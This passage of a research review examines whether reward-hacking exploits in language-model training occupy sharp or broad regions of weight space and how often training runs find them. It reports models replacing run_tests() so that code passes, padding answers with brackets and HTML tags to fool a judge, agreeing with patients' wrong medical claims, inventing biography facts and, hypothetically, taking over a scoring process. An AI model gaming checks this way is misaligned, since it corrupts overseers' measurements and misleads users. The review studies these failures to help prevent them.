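Reinforcement learning on language models starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so the region around a pretrained model matters more for this question. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) sampled this region by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models. They made 500 altered copies of each model and checked whether each copy did better on various tasks.

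Larger models had many more good neighbours. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola call these dense neighbourhoods of task experts "thickets".

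If the noise had no systematic effect, about half the copies would match or beat the original by chance, so the figures of 60% and 64% are only about 10 and 14 points above chance. Part of the rise could therefore come from larger models tolerating this much noise better. But Gan and Isola also found that the share of copies beating the original by a given margin, such as five percentage points, rose with model size. The copies tended to be specialists, and those that improved most on one task often got worse at others.

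Gan and Isola then turned random sampling into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, with noise scales from 0.001 to 0.003, and scores each on 200 training examples. The best 50 vote on the answer to each test question. They compared RandOpt with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO (which trains a second network to predict reward), and with evolution strategies (ES), which moves the weights step by step towards noisy copies that scored well. All the methods used the same amount of training computation. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. In USPTO, a chemistry task, the model sorts reactions into ten classes.

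| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, USPTO | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
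| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

RandOpt did well on most tasks, but its answers came from a vote among 50 models, while the other methods gave a single answer. When PPO, GRPO and ES also voted over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model. RandOpt did much worse with only its best model than with 50. RandOpt also failed almost completely on networks with no pretraining, as we would expect from the Pythia estimate.

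### Are the experts really in the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then matched most of them without changing any weights. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Dufour and colleagues made each "copy" of the model by adding a random bias to these scores, so one copy might slightly favour "so" and another "then". Each copy kept the same bias for every token and every question. They otherwise followed RandOpt's procedure, using a small set of examples to select the best copies and taking a vote at the end.

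On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the OLMo model from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when noise was added to all the weights with the same number of copies. Across 28 combinations of model and task, with 5,000 copies each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22. Sampling 50 answers from the original model and taking a vote gave 77.7% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require a thicket of experts. They accept that the weights nearby might still have useful structure, especially in models with more than 7 billion weights, the largest size in their language experiments.

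This criticism is strongest against RandOpt's final scores. Voting can't explain why so many single copies beat the original, since Gan and Isola counted those individually. The criticism may also matter less for exploits than for expertise. Dufour and colleagues found that noise in the weights acts mostly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of those shifts reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's top choice of token. Shifting the logits may be a shallow way to improve at mathematics, but some exploits are equally shallow. A copy whose noise happens to favour an opening brace is still a weight setting that produces the exploit, even if its internal reasoning has barely changed.

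Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain the thickets differently in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They found that adding one vector to the hidden states at each layer, the same for every input, could work about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. They suggest that the pretrained model already has the ability and only needs a shift in its hidden states to show it. On this account, random noise succeeds when it happens to move the model into the region where the ability shows.

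To test this, they measured the width of that region for nine behaviours in 18 models. The behaviours included answering in a particular language, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. For each one they trained a vector and recorded how far they could change its length and direction while keeping at least half the gain. They then ran a random search with 300 noisy copies at several noise scales, kept the 20 that scored best and tested them on new examples. The search found at least one working copy for 17% of the model–behaviour pairs in the widest quarter, and for none in the narrowest quarter. It found none of the three behaviours with the narrowest regions in any model. Among the eight models where the search found anything, width and success had a rank correlation of 0.43.

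Gröger and colleagues measured width in the space of hidden states, so their result doesn't directly measure volume in parameter space. Some other property, such as how well the model can perform the behaviour, could also make a region both wide and easy to find. But their results do show that having many mathematics experts near a pretrained model doesn't mean every behaviour is common there. Even in the widest quarter, the search found nothing for 83% of pairs. Researchers would therefore need to measure each exploit separately to learn whether it is common near a pretrained model.

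### If exploits were as dense as experts

If exploits were as common around pretrained models as Gan and Isola's experts, those exploits would not be isolated enough for training to miss them. Avoiding gradients wouldn't keep them from being found either, since a search that only samples and selects weights would find them too.

If an exploit scores higher than any honest policy and 1% of the copies use it, RandOpt's 5,000 samples contain about 50 exploiting copies, enough to fill every place in the final vote. At 0.1% there would be about five, and the honest copies would usually outvote them. At one in a million, the search would have a 99.5% chance of missing the exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise notes that choosing the best of several outputs can make a rare exploit common without changing the model that generates it, but only if the exploit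 is among the samples. In one production system the paper describes, a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

No published experiment appears to have counted how many weight perturbations produce exploits. The closest is a count of outputs by Lyu and colleagues, who found that 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting policy (about 1 in 9,200) fell into any of 14 families of hacking patterns. All of those responses came from a single setting of the weights, so the count doesn't measure how many nearby settings would hack half the time, or even one time in ten.

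The answer would also depend on what counts as an exploiting copy. A copy that raised the exploit's rate from 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 92 would score almost the same as the original, so a search for high scores would miss it. But reinforcement learning starting from that copy would sample the exploit 100 times as often, so hacking could become common much sooner. For predicting the results of training, the density of such copies may matter more than the density of copies with fully developed exploits.

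Existing thicket experiments select copies by score, so they can't supply the count unless someone audits the outputs. Their results include gains that weren't improvements in ability. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that 12.3 percentage points came from problems the original model had got wrong. Another 19.0 points came from problems it had solved but answered in a format that the checker rejected. Fixing the format isn't an exploit, since the answers were right, but the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a gain in ability.

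The chemistry task comes closer to an exploit. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Dufour and colleagues found that voting over ordinary samples never scored above 6.9%, while selecting and combining noisy copies scored 24.9%. Most of that gain had little to do with chemistry, because the selected copies together gave the most common class for 76% of the reactions, and a program that always gave that class would have scored 31.9%. Random search had found a policy close to a constant answer, the kind that theory suggests could occupy a broad region.

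Coding tasks allow worse exploits. Gan and Isola's programming prompts include tests that the model's code should pass, so a copy that hard-coded the expected outputs could look like an expert programmer. Checking whether the copy also improves on other tasks wouldn't distinguish it from a genuine specialist, because both would probably improve on one task and do no better, or worse, on the rest. Telling them apart would require reading the outputs or running the code on hidden tests.

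Extreme exploits are probably much rarer in such a sample, since a small random shift in token preferences seems unlikely to produce every step of taking over a scoring process. Gröger and colleagues never found some behaviours, which suggests that some regions are too narrow for a few hundred samples to hit. But in Gan and Isola's count, the density of task experts rose steeply with model size, and the largest model had 32 billion weights. If the density of exploits rises in the same way, a low count in a small model would be weak evidence of a low count in a large one.

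## Measuring how flat exploit solutions are

Researchers can also study the solutions that training has already reached. If exploits are sharp, models trained with a method that steers away from sharp solutions should hack less often. Two teams have trained language models with methods that should steer away from sharp solutions, and both saw less hacking than with standard training. But neither team measured how flat a fully developed exploit was, so the reduction could have other causes.

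### From flat weights to an accurate reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, makes the most direct case that exploits are sharp. Instead of maximising the expected proxy reward, J, their method maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this gradient regularisation. In practice, they compute the gradient, move the weights a short way along it and compute it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to reduce the penalty.

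They argue that this keeps the proxy reward accurate, starting from the claim that the penalty favours flat maxima. The sides of a sharp peak are steep, so the penalty makes training less likely to climb them, although it has no effect at the top of any smooth peak, where the gradient is zero. If the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood, the reward can't change much within it.

Next, Ackermann and colleagues argue that flatness in the weights makes the policy's outputs robust. They treat each output as a point in a continuous space, sampled from a Gaussian distribution. The weights control the centre of the distribution but not its spread, and a small change to the weights shifts the centre slightly. If the weights can shift the centre in every direction, a reward that is robust to all small changes in the weights is also robust to small shifts in the output. They also assume that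 the proxy reward is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate. Two similar outputs from a flat policy will therefore rarely have very different proxy rewards.

Finally, they assume that the true reward, which measures what the designers actually want, changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs. Two outputs a distance δ apart then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some larger number K, the proxy must be wrong about them. To measure the error, Ackermann and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer one output to another with probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in reward. If two sampled outputs form such a pair with probability P, the proxy's average prediction error is greater than the true reward's by at least

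2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

For example, if Lδ is 0.5 and K is 2, people would prefer neither output in such a pair more than 62% of the time, but the proxy would predict that they prefer one of them at least 88% of the time. If a tenth of all sampled pairs were like this, the excess error would be at least 0.013 nats.

Under this inequality, steep differences in proxy reward imply errors, but the proxy can also be wrong where its reward is flat. If it gives the same undeserved score to every output in a large neighbourhood, P is zero and so is the bound.

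The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, so there is no obvious distance between outputs. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that in mathematics the true reward might still change sharply between outputs with similar meanings, because only one answer is correct.

For exploits, the bigger problem is the Gaussian policy's fixed spread. The policy keeps sampling outputs around its mean, so it loses reward if the mean sits on a narrow peak. A language model can put almost all its probability on one string. If a judge accepts that string and rejects every similar one, the reward is extremely sharp in output space, but it may still be flat around the weights that produce the string.

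### Gradients and sharpness during training

Ackermann and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could check the accuracy of the proxy reward model used in training. To measure sharpness at each checkpoint, they applied 32 random perturbations to the weights and recorded the largest drop in expected proxy reward.

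These runs also used a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The researchers periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error fell together.

This fits the theory, but some of the agreement follows from how sharpness is measured. Away from a maximum, a perturbation changes the reward partly through the gradient. If the perturbations are Gaussian, the gradient alone would make the largest of 32 drops about twice the noise scale times the gradient's length. A longer gradient therefore raises the measured sharpness even if the curvature doesn't change. All three quantities may also depend on how far training has progressed since the last reset, so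 they could fall together without one causing another.

The resets did improve the summaries. The larger reward model scored the trained policy's summary higher than the reference summary 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% when the reference model stayed fixed. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as the best policy under a proportionally weaker KL penalty, but weakening the penalty did not work as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the path training takes rather than from a change in the optimum.

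To study reward hacking, Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K maths problems, with another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer with each response and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, a policy with 0.5 billion weights soon learned to get high scores by adding excess brackets and new HTML tags. Its scores rose sharply while its true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, and the gradient grew as the hacking began.

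The table gives the final test accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes runs in which a simple rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers.

| Training method | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
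| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Under the judge, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability to give correct answers when trained without regularisation, while gradient regularisation raised its accuracy by 30 points. But the results for this model appear to come from single runs, whereas those for the smaller one average three seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap between the two.

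Gradient regularisation also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when a rule checked the answers, so part of its benefit is unrelated to fooling a judge. The KL penalty prevented most of the larger model's collapse by keeping the policy near its starting point, without targeting flatness. However, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which strengthening a KL penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

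The gradient could have grown during training even if the finished exploit was flat. In the toy policy with a single weight, which hacks with probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p). This is close to zero while the exploit is rare, peaks at 1/4 when the policy hacks half the time, and returns to nearly zero once the policy almost always hacks. The finished exploit is flat because the weight can then keep growing indefinitely without reducing the reward.

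Gradient regularisation would still stop this policy from hacking. With γ = 10, a policy that started with a low hacking rate would get stuck at about 6%, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. The penalty blocks the steep path to the exploit, even though the exploit is flat. Something similar could have happened on GSM8K, where Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient but reported no sharpness measurements for the hacked models.

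### Sharp reward models for images

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) studies a similar idea in image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many steps. Developers can fine-tune it with a reward model that predicts which images people prefer, but the generator sometimes learns to hack the reward model.

Kim and Sim compare such hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong answer. They define the sharpness of the reward as the largest drop in score that a small change to the image's pixels can cause, and estimate it by taking one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They track this sharpness while fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and use two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human preference. Sharpness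 correlated with the PickScore ratings at −0.802 and with the ImageReward ratings at −0.669, so the images tended to get worse by these measures as the reward became sharper.

These figures measure how the score responds to changes in pixels, not how the generator responds to changes in its weights, so they aren't evidence about the size of a region of parameter space. The correlations also come from following a model through training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

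Only the study's training method involves weights. At each step, Kim and Sim find a small change to the weights that lowers the reward, then update the model using the gradient at the changed weights. They also tried perturbing the pixels in the same way, and perturbing both at once.

Perturbing the weights alone raised the training reward from 25.12 to 31.56 and the ImageReward rating from 0.032 to 0.511 for a fine-tuning method called AlignProp. For DRTune, a stronger method, the same change raised the ImageReward rating slightly but lowered the PickScore rating and the training reward. Perturbing both weights and pixels improved all three scores for every method in this comparison. Human judges in a small study of 17 people also favoured the images produced by perturbing both.

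The training reward rose, which suggests that the perturbations helped training find better solutions in general. If the unregularised generator had found an exploit on a tall, narrow peak and the new method had only kept it away from that peak, the training reward should have fallen. The perturbations may also have reduced hacking, since the ratings that training didn't target improved too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

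### Training with noisy weights

Evolution strategies (ES) rely on perturbations even more heavily, because they score only noisy copies of the weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

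On average, these steps climb a smoothed version of the reward, which at any point is the mean reward of the noisy copies around it. Near a maximum where the quadratic approximation holds, the smoothed reward is approximately

J − (s²/2)(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d),

where the h's are the curvatures in the d principal directions. The sharper the maximum, the more reward the noise removes.

With s = 0.001, an exploit that scores 0.1 higher than the intended solution loses its advantage if the sum of its curvatures is 200,000 larger. In a model with seven billion weights, that difference averages only about 0.00003 per weight. ES could therefore be very sensitive to small differences in flatness, although real regions often differ greatly from the quadratic approximation.

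The formula also implies that ES might reject an exploit that occupies a larger region than the intended solution, because the smoothed reward depends on the sum of the curvatures, while volume depends on their product. A few extremely sharp directions can dominate the sum while reducing the volume only slightly.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO on a task that is easy to hack. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for short answers, but not directly for correct ones. The only two training questions were what 3 plus 5 is and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. They tested GRPO without a KL penalty and at ten penalty strengths, and ES without a penalty at three noise scales. They ran each setting with four seeds.

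With no KL penalty or the weakest one, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES never hacked the reward, even though its average rewards at the two larger noise scales (0.889 and 0.919) were higher than GRPO's at the two settings where GRPO sometimes hacked (0.867 and 0.871). But the GRPO averages exclude the hacked models, so they don't show whether nonsense scored higher than the answers ES found.

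Eight ES runs at those two noise scales are a small sample. If ES hacked in a quarter of runs, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no hacking in eight. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, adds new tasks but leaves this experiment unchanged. The abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES.

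Qiu and colleagues explain the result partly by flatness. ES needs a neighbourhood of good weights, and they argue that a hacked solution usually doesn't have one. They cite 2018 work on smaller networks by Joel Lehman and colleagues, which gives some support to the idea that ES finds flatter solutions. In that work, networks trained with ES tolerated perturbations to their weights better than networks trained with another gradient estimate. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that noise smooths out a jagged reward landscape, but say that direct evidence for this is still needed.

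Their other explanation is that ES may never have discovered the exploit, in which case the exploit's flatness made no difference. GRPO picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol, which training can then reinforce. In their version of ES, every copy of the model always picks its most probable token, so a rare symbol appears only if the noise in the weights makes it the top choice.

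The discovery explanation seems at least as plausible for this task. The reward was for short answers, so a huge variety of short nonsense strings would presumably have scored well, and the exploit doesn't sound like a narrow peak. The researchers could have tested the flatness explanation by starting ES from a model that already printed nonsense. If the exploit were sharp, ES should have moved away from it.

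Other researchers have compared ES with GRPO, but apparently not on a task with a known exploit. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with both methods on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. The two methods reached similar accuracies, but after the first task ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.28 from their starting point, compared with 1.00 for GRPO.

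Most of the distance that ES moves the weights is random drift. With only 30 noisy copies per step, the estimated direction is mostly random, and nothing corrects the error in directions that don't affect the task. Hoy and colleagues show that the weights then drift like a random walk. If each step has size a, a model with d weights moves a distance of about a√(dT/N) after T steps with N copies. With their settings and four billion weights, the formula gives about 87, almost exactly the distance they measured. A large distance is therefore no sign that ES has found a special kind of solution.

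The ES and GRPO solutions seem to belong to the same broad region. Hoy and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from one to the other and found no significant drop in accuracy along the way. This counts against Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that ES finds distinctly different kinds of solutions, at least on tasks without an exploit.

Hoy and colleagues also moved the weights from the starting model to each trained solution and beyond. Accuracy rose quickly along the direction GRPO had taken, then fell quickly past the trained solution. It changed far more slowly along the direction ES had taken. These models had learned to do the tasks as intended, so the steepness came from the training method and not from hacking. To find out whether exploits are sharper, researchers would need to compare exploits with honest solutions from the same training method.

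Qiu and colleagues also found that ES stayed closer to the original model's output probabilities than GRPO did, which might have protected it from hacking. But ES doesn't always stay closer. When Hoy and colleagues trained on several tasks in sequence, training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry outputs by 0.62 nats with ES but only 0.01 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that ES made models forget more of their earlier abilities than GRPO did.

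### Exploits on broad plateaus

Ackermann and colleagues admit that their method could favour maxima that are flat but wrong. If the proxy reward has such maxima, gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They saw no sign of this in their experiments and say they don't know of any proxy rewards with such maxima.

Some of the exploits that other researchers have found may be flat solutions. The lone opening brace earned the same undeserved reward on many unrelated problems, and a model may not need precise weights to always print it. In the programming experiments, the model could exploit the loophole by writing its replacement for run_tests() in many different ways. Neither case proves that either solution is flat, since nobody appears to have perturbed the weights and measured the result, but both show that a proxy reward can be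 wrong over a wide range of outputs.

A commenter in an online discussion of ES objected more generally that exploits aren't a natural category for the model or the reward function, so there is little reason to expect them all to have the same shape. Suppose a designer rewards short answers and the model learns to reply with a single symbol. This is an exploit if the designer wanted useful answers, but it is the intended solution if the designer wanted a single symbol. The weights and the reward are identical in both cases, so the flatness is too. The commenter suggested adding increasing amounts of noise to the weights of reward-hacking solutions and measuring how the reward changes. Researchers have run noise tests on broadly misaligned models, but apparently not on matched pairs of exploits and honest solutions.

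The objection rules out a universal law, but narrower patterns could still exist. Many exploits of learned judges and reward models work because the scorer makes mistakes on outputs unlike those it learned from. Kim and Sim's comparison with adversarial attacks makes sense for these exploits, because such mistakes can depend on small details of an image or a text. A flawed program for checking answers may instead accept anything that meets one simple condition, and in that case there is no reason to expect a sharp peak.

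These experiments all involved ordinary exploits, such as stray brackets, nonsense symbols and flawed images. An extreme exploit might be sharper because it needs many steps to go right. Suppose that taking over a scoring process takes 20 steps, and that noise in the weights lowers the chance of success at each step from 100% to 98%. The chance of completing all 20 then falls to 67%, while a one-step exploit would still work 98% of the time. A method that averages reward over noisy weights would therefore penalise the longer exploit more, but it would penalise an honest task just as much if it had 20 steps that were equally sensitive to noise.

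## Repeating the same training run

Researchers can measure how often training leads to hacking by repeating a run with different seeds and counting the runs that end in hacking. Flatness doesn't measure this, because it describes only the weights around a solution.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave early evidence that hacking follows a regular course. They trained language models against a proxy reward model and used a larger "gold" reward model to judge true quality. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. This regularity suggests that the decline didn't depend on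 a chance discovery. But average quality can't show whether separate runs found the same exploit, so testing that requires an exploit that a program can recognise.

### Ten hacked runs in ten

The run_tests() loophole meets this need, because a program can check whether an answer replaces the tests and whether it passes the real ones. *Steering RL Training* used three seeds for each setup and trained for 200 steps. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts. With the loophole open and no countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. In evaluations after training, these models hacked 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time they wrote a correct program but replaced the tests anyway. The evaluations gave the function a different name, such as verify_answer(), so the models had learned more than a single function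 name.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the experiment to ten seeds and 400 steps. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. Every run started from the same weights, and the model hacked the reward in all ten.

Easier problems made hacking less reliable. The standard training set contained problems that the model initially solved about 20% of the time, and all ten runs on it hacked. When Wong and colleagues used a set that the model solved 49% of the time, only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. These samples are small. If difficulty had no effect on whether a run hacks, all four runs that did not hack would fall in the easier group about 4% of the time. The delay is stronger evidence, since a difference that large would arise by chance less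 than once in a thousand times.

The main cause is probably GRPO's comparison of rollouts, as it was on Lyu and colleagues' easy problems. GRPO measures each reward in standard deviations from the average for the same problem. If one rollout in 16 hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of those 15 solve the problem honestly instead, the hack's reward is only about 0.9 standard deviations above average, the same as each honest answer's.

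Wong and colleagues continued the runs on easy problems to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in how often the models hacked, which suggests that the honest runs weren't just slower to start hacking. However, the extra steps may have had little effect if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was already low. If the result holds, the same starting weights led to hacking under some seeds and to honest programming under others. Because training is random, a starting point can have a 60% chance of ending at an exploit, rather than being simply inside or outside the exploit's basin of attraction.

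In another of the study's environments, which rewards sycophancy, the model answers medical questions from patients, each followed by a leading question, such as whether smoking helps to strengthen the gums. Half of the leading questions suggest a correct answer and half an incorrect one. The model receives a reward of 1 if it agrees with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's incorrect suggestion. Over ten seeds, training raised the rate of agreement with incorrect suggestions to about 23 percentage points above that of models trained without this partial credit. Training also made phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more common, although the reward didn't depend on them.

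Wong and colleagues call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy here because a correct answer earns twice as much. But the model could initially answer only about 25% of the training questions correctly, whereas always agreeing with the patient would earn an average reward of 0.75. Training can therefore move towards an exploit that isn't the best policy in parameter space, as long as the exploit is easy to move towards and earns more than the model otherwise could at the time.

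In a third environment, Wong and colleagues doubled the reward for detail in short biographies, and the model began to invent facts. Across ten seeds, its average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a checker could verify fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Each final figure had a standard error of about 0.01, so individual runs typically differed by only about 0.03. The ten runs ended with nearly the same behaviour, at least by these measures.

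### How soon a run finds the exploit

Early sampling of the exploit helps to explain why the coding runs agreed. If each rollout independently has a 0.09% chance of containing the exploit, a run has a probability of 1 − 0.9991^5120, or about 99%, of sampling it at least once in the 5,120 rollouts of its first 20 steps. On average, the first example appears during the fifth step. Most of the 80 to 100 steps before hacking took over must therefore have gone into strengthening a behaviour that the model had already tried.

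If the exploit's base rate is one in a billion, as in the earlier toy case, a run of 200 steps (51,200 rollouts) has only a 0.005% chance of sampling it. A 50% chance would take about 2.7 million steps. If none of ten such runs learned the exploit, we would learn almost nothing about whether training tends toward the exploit once it appears.

Between these extremes, runs with different seeds should give different results. If an exploit has a base rate of about 1 in 74,000, about half of 200-step runs would never sample it. Mixed results could mean that the exploit is hard to discover, or that it is easy to discover but training often reinforces honest answers instead. The second explanation seems to fit the easy coding problems, unless the base rate was far lower on them.

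The calculation overstates the chance of sampling a rewarded hack because the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no more than ordinary wrong answers. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the chance would be 37% within 20 steps and 84% within 80. The base rate can also change during training. Learning to solve problems honestly might make the exploit rarer before the model tries it, and learning a simple exploit might make a more extreme one more likely.

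Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested rarity directly. The researchers asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They trained a separate model for each word, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps until half of the stories used it |
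|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by the last step, and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that a hack isn't safe however rare it is, and that rare hacks just take longer.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The base rates exactly match counts of 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in 640 stories. If those were the counts, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Even at 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps before training had any effect. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify an exploit that appears a few times early on, but not that it will find one millions of times rarer.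 Adding a word to a story also takes no skill, unlike taking over a scoring process.

Other experiments in the same study varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text that met a list of requirements. The model also earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it had to meet every requirement to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When the visible reward was the average over seven requirements, which the model could gradually improve, "silver" took 77 steps to become that common. But when the task was so easy that the model always earned the full visible reward, "silver" took only about 50 steps.

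This last result seems to conflict with the finding that easier problems reduce hacking, but the difference probably comes from the rewards. A hack in the coding environment gains nothing on a problem the model can already solve, while the word "silver" adds reward even to a perfect text. Once the visible reward stops varying, training can increase the total reward only through the word. Training should therefore keep reinforcing an exploit that scores above every honest answer, even after the model has mastered the task.

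### When hacking takes over

Even when an exploit recurs, its timing can vary widely. *SimHack*, a study from Google Research and the University of Illinois, collected 325 runs under 33 recipes. A recipe fixes the initial model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. The runs used Qwen3-4B or the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and 305 of them had the run_tests() loophole. The study defines hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

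The researchers ran eight of the Qwen3-4B recipes ten times each. To see how much onset varied by chance, they repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The predictions were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. If each recipe is run only once, a chance difference could therefore easily look like an effect of the recipe. For example, Prime Intellect reports that telling the 1B model not to write about metals moved the onset of hacking from step 64 to step 41, but a difference of that size needs more than one run of each kind to be convincing.

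In some comparisons, the policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. Sampling more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, as the discovery calculation suggests, and so did starting with the easiest problems. The researchers also designed four orderings to delay hacking, and onset under these came 96.6% later on average than under four simpler ones. The initial weights, the problems and the loophole were the same throughout, so the order of the problems alone could nearly double the time to onset.

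The researchers could predict much of this with a simulator that contains no neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, scores them against one another as GRPO does, and uses the results to adjust the probabilities for every problem. The researchers estimated the size of these adjustments from ten runs of the 0.6B model. The simulator then predicted the median onset for the eight recipes on the 4B model with an average error of 11%. Estimating the median from five real runs of each recipe gave more than twice that error.

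The two models have different parameter spaces, but hacking spread similarly enough in both for the predictions to transfer. So how often a model tries an ordinary exploit and how strongly training reinforces it seem to be enough to predict when the exploit will take over, without measuring the region it occupies. The region's geometry could still matter, since it may affect how much reinforcing a hack on one problem changes behaviour on others. The simulator estimates that influence from real runs but doesn't explain it. It also needs reference runs in which the exploit appears, so it can't predict the onset of an exploit that no run has sampled.

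The study doesn't report how many of the 325 runs never reached onset. Its analysis counts such a run as reaching onset at the last step, so it doesn't distinguish late hacking from none. But in one recipe, which lowered the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, presumably none of the ten runs reached onset before training ended. Every split of those runs gave identical figures for both halves, and ten separate runs are unlikely to all reach onset at the same step.

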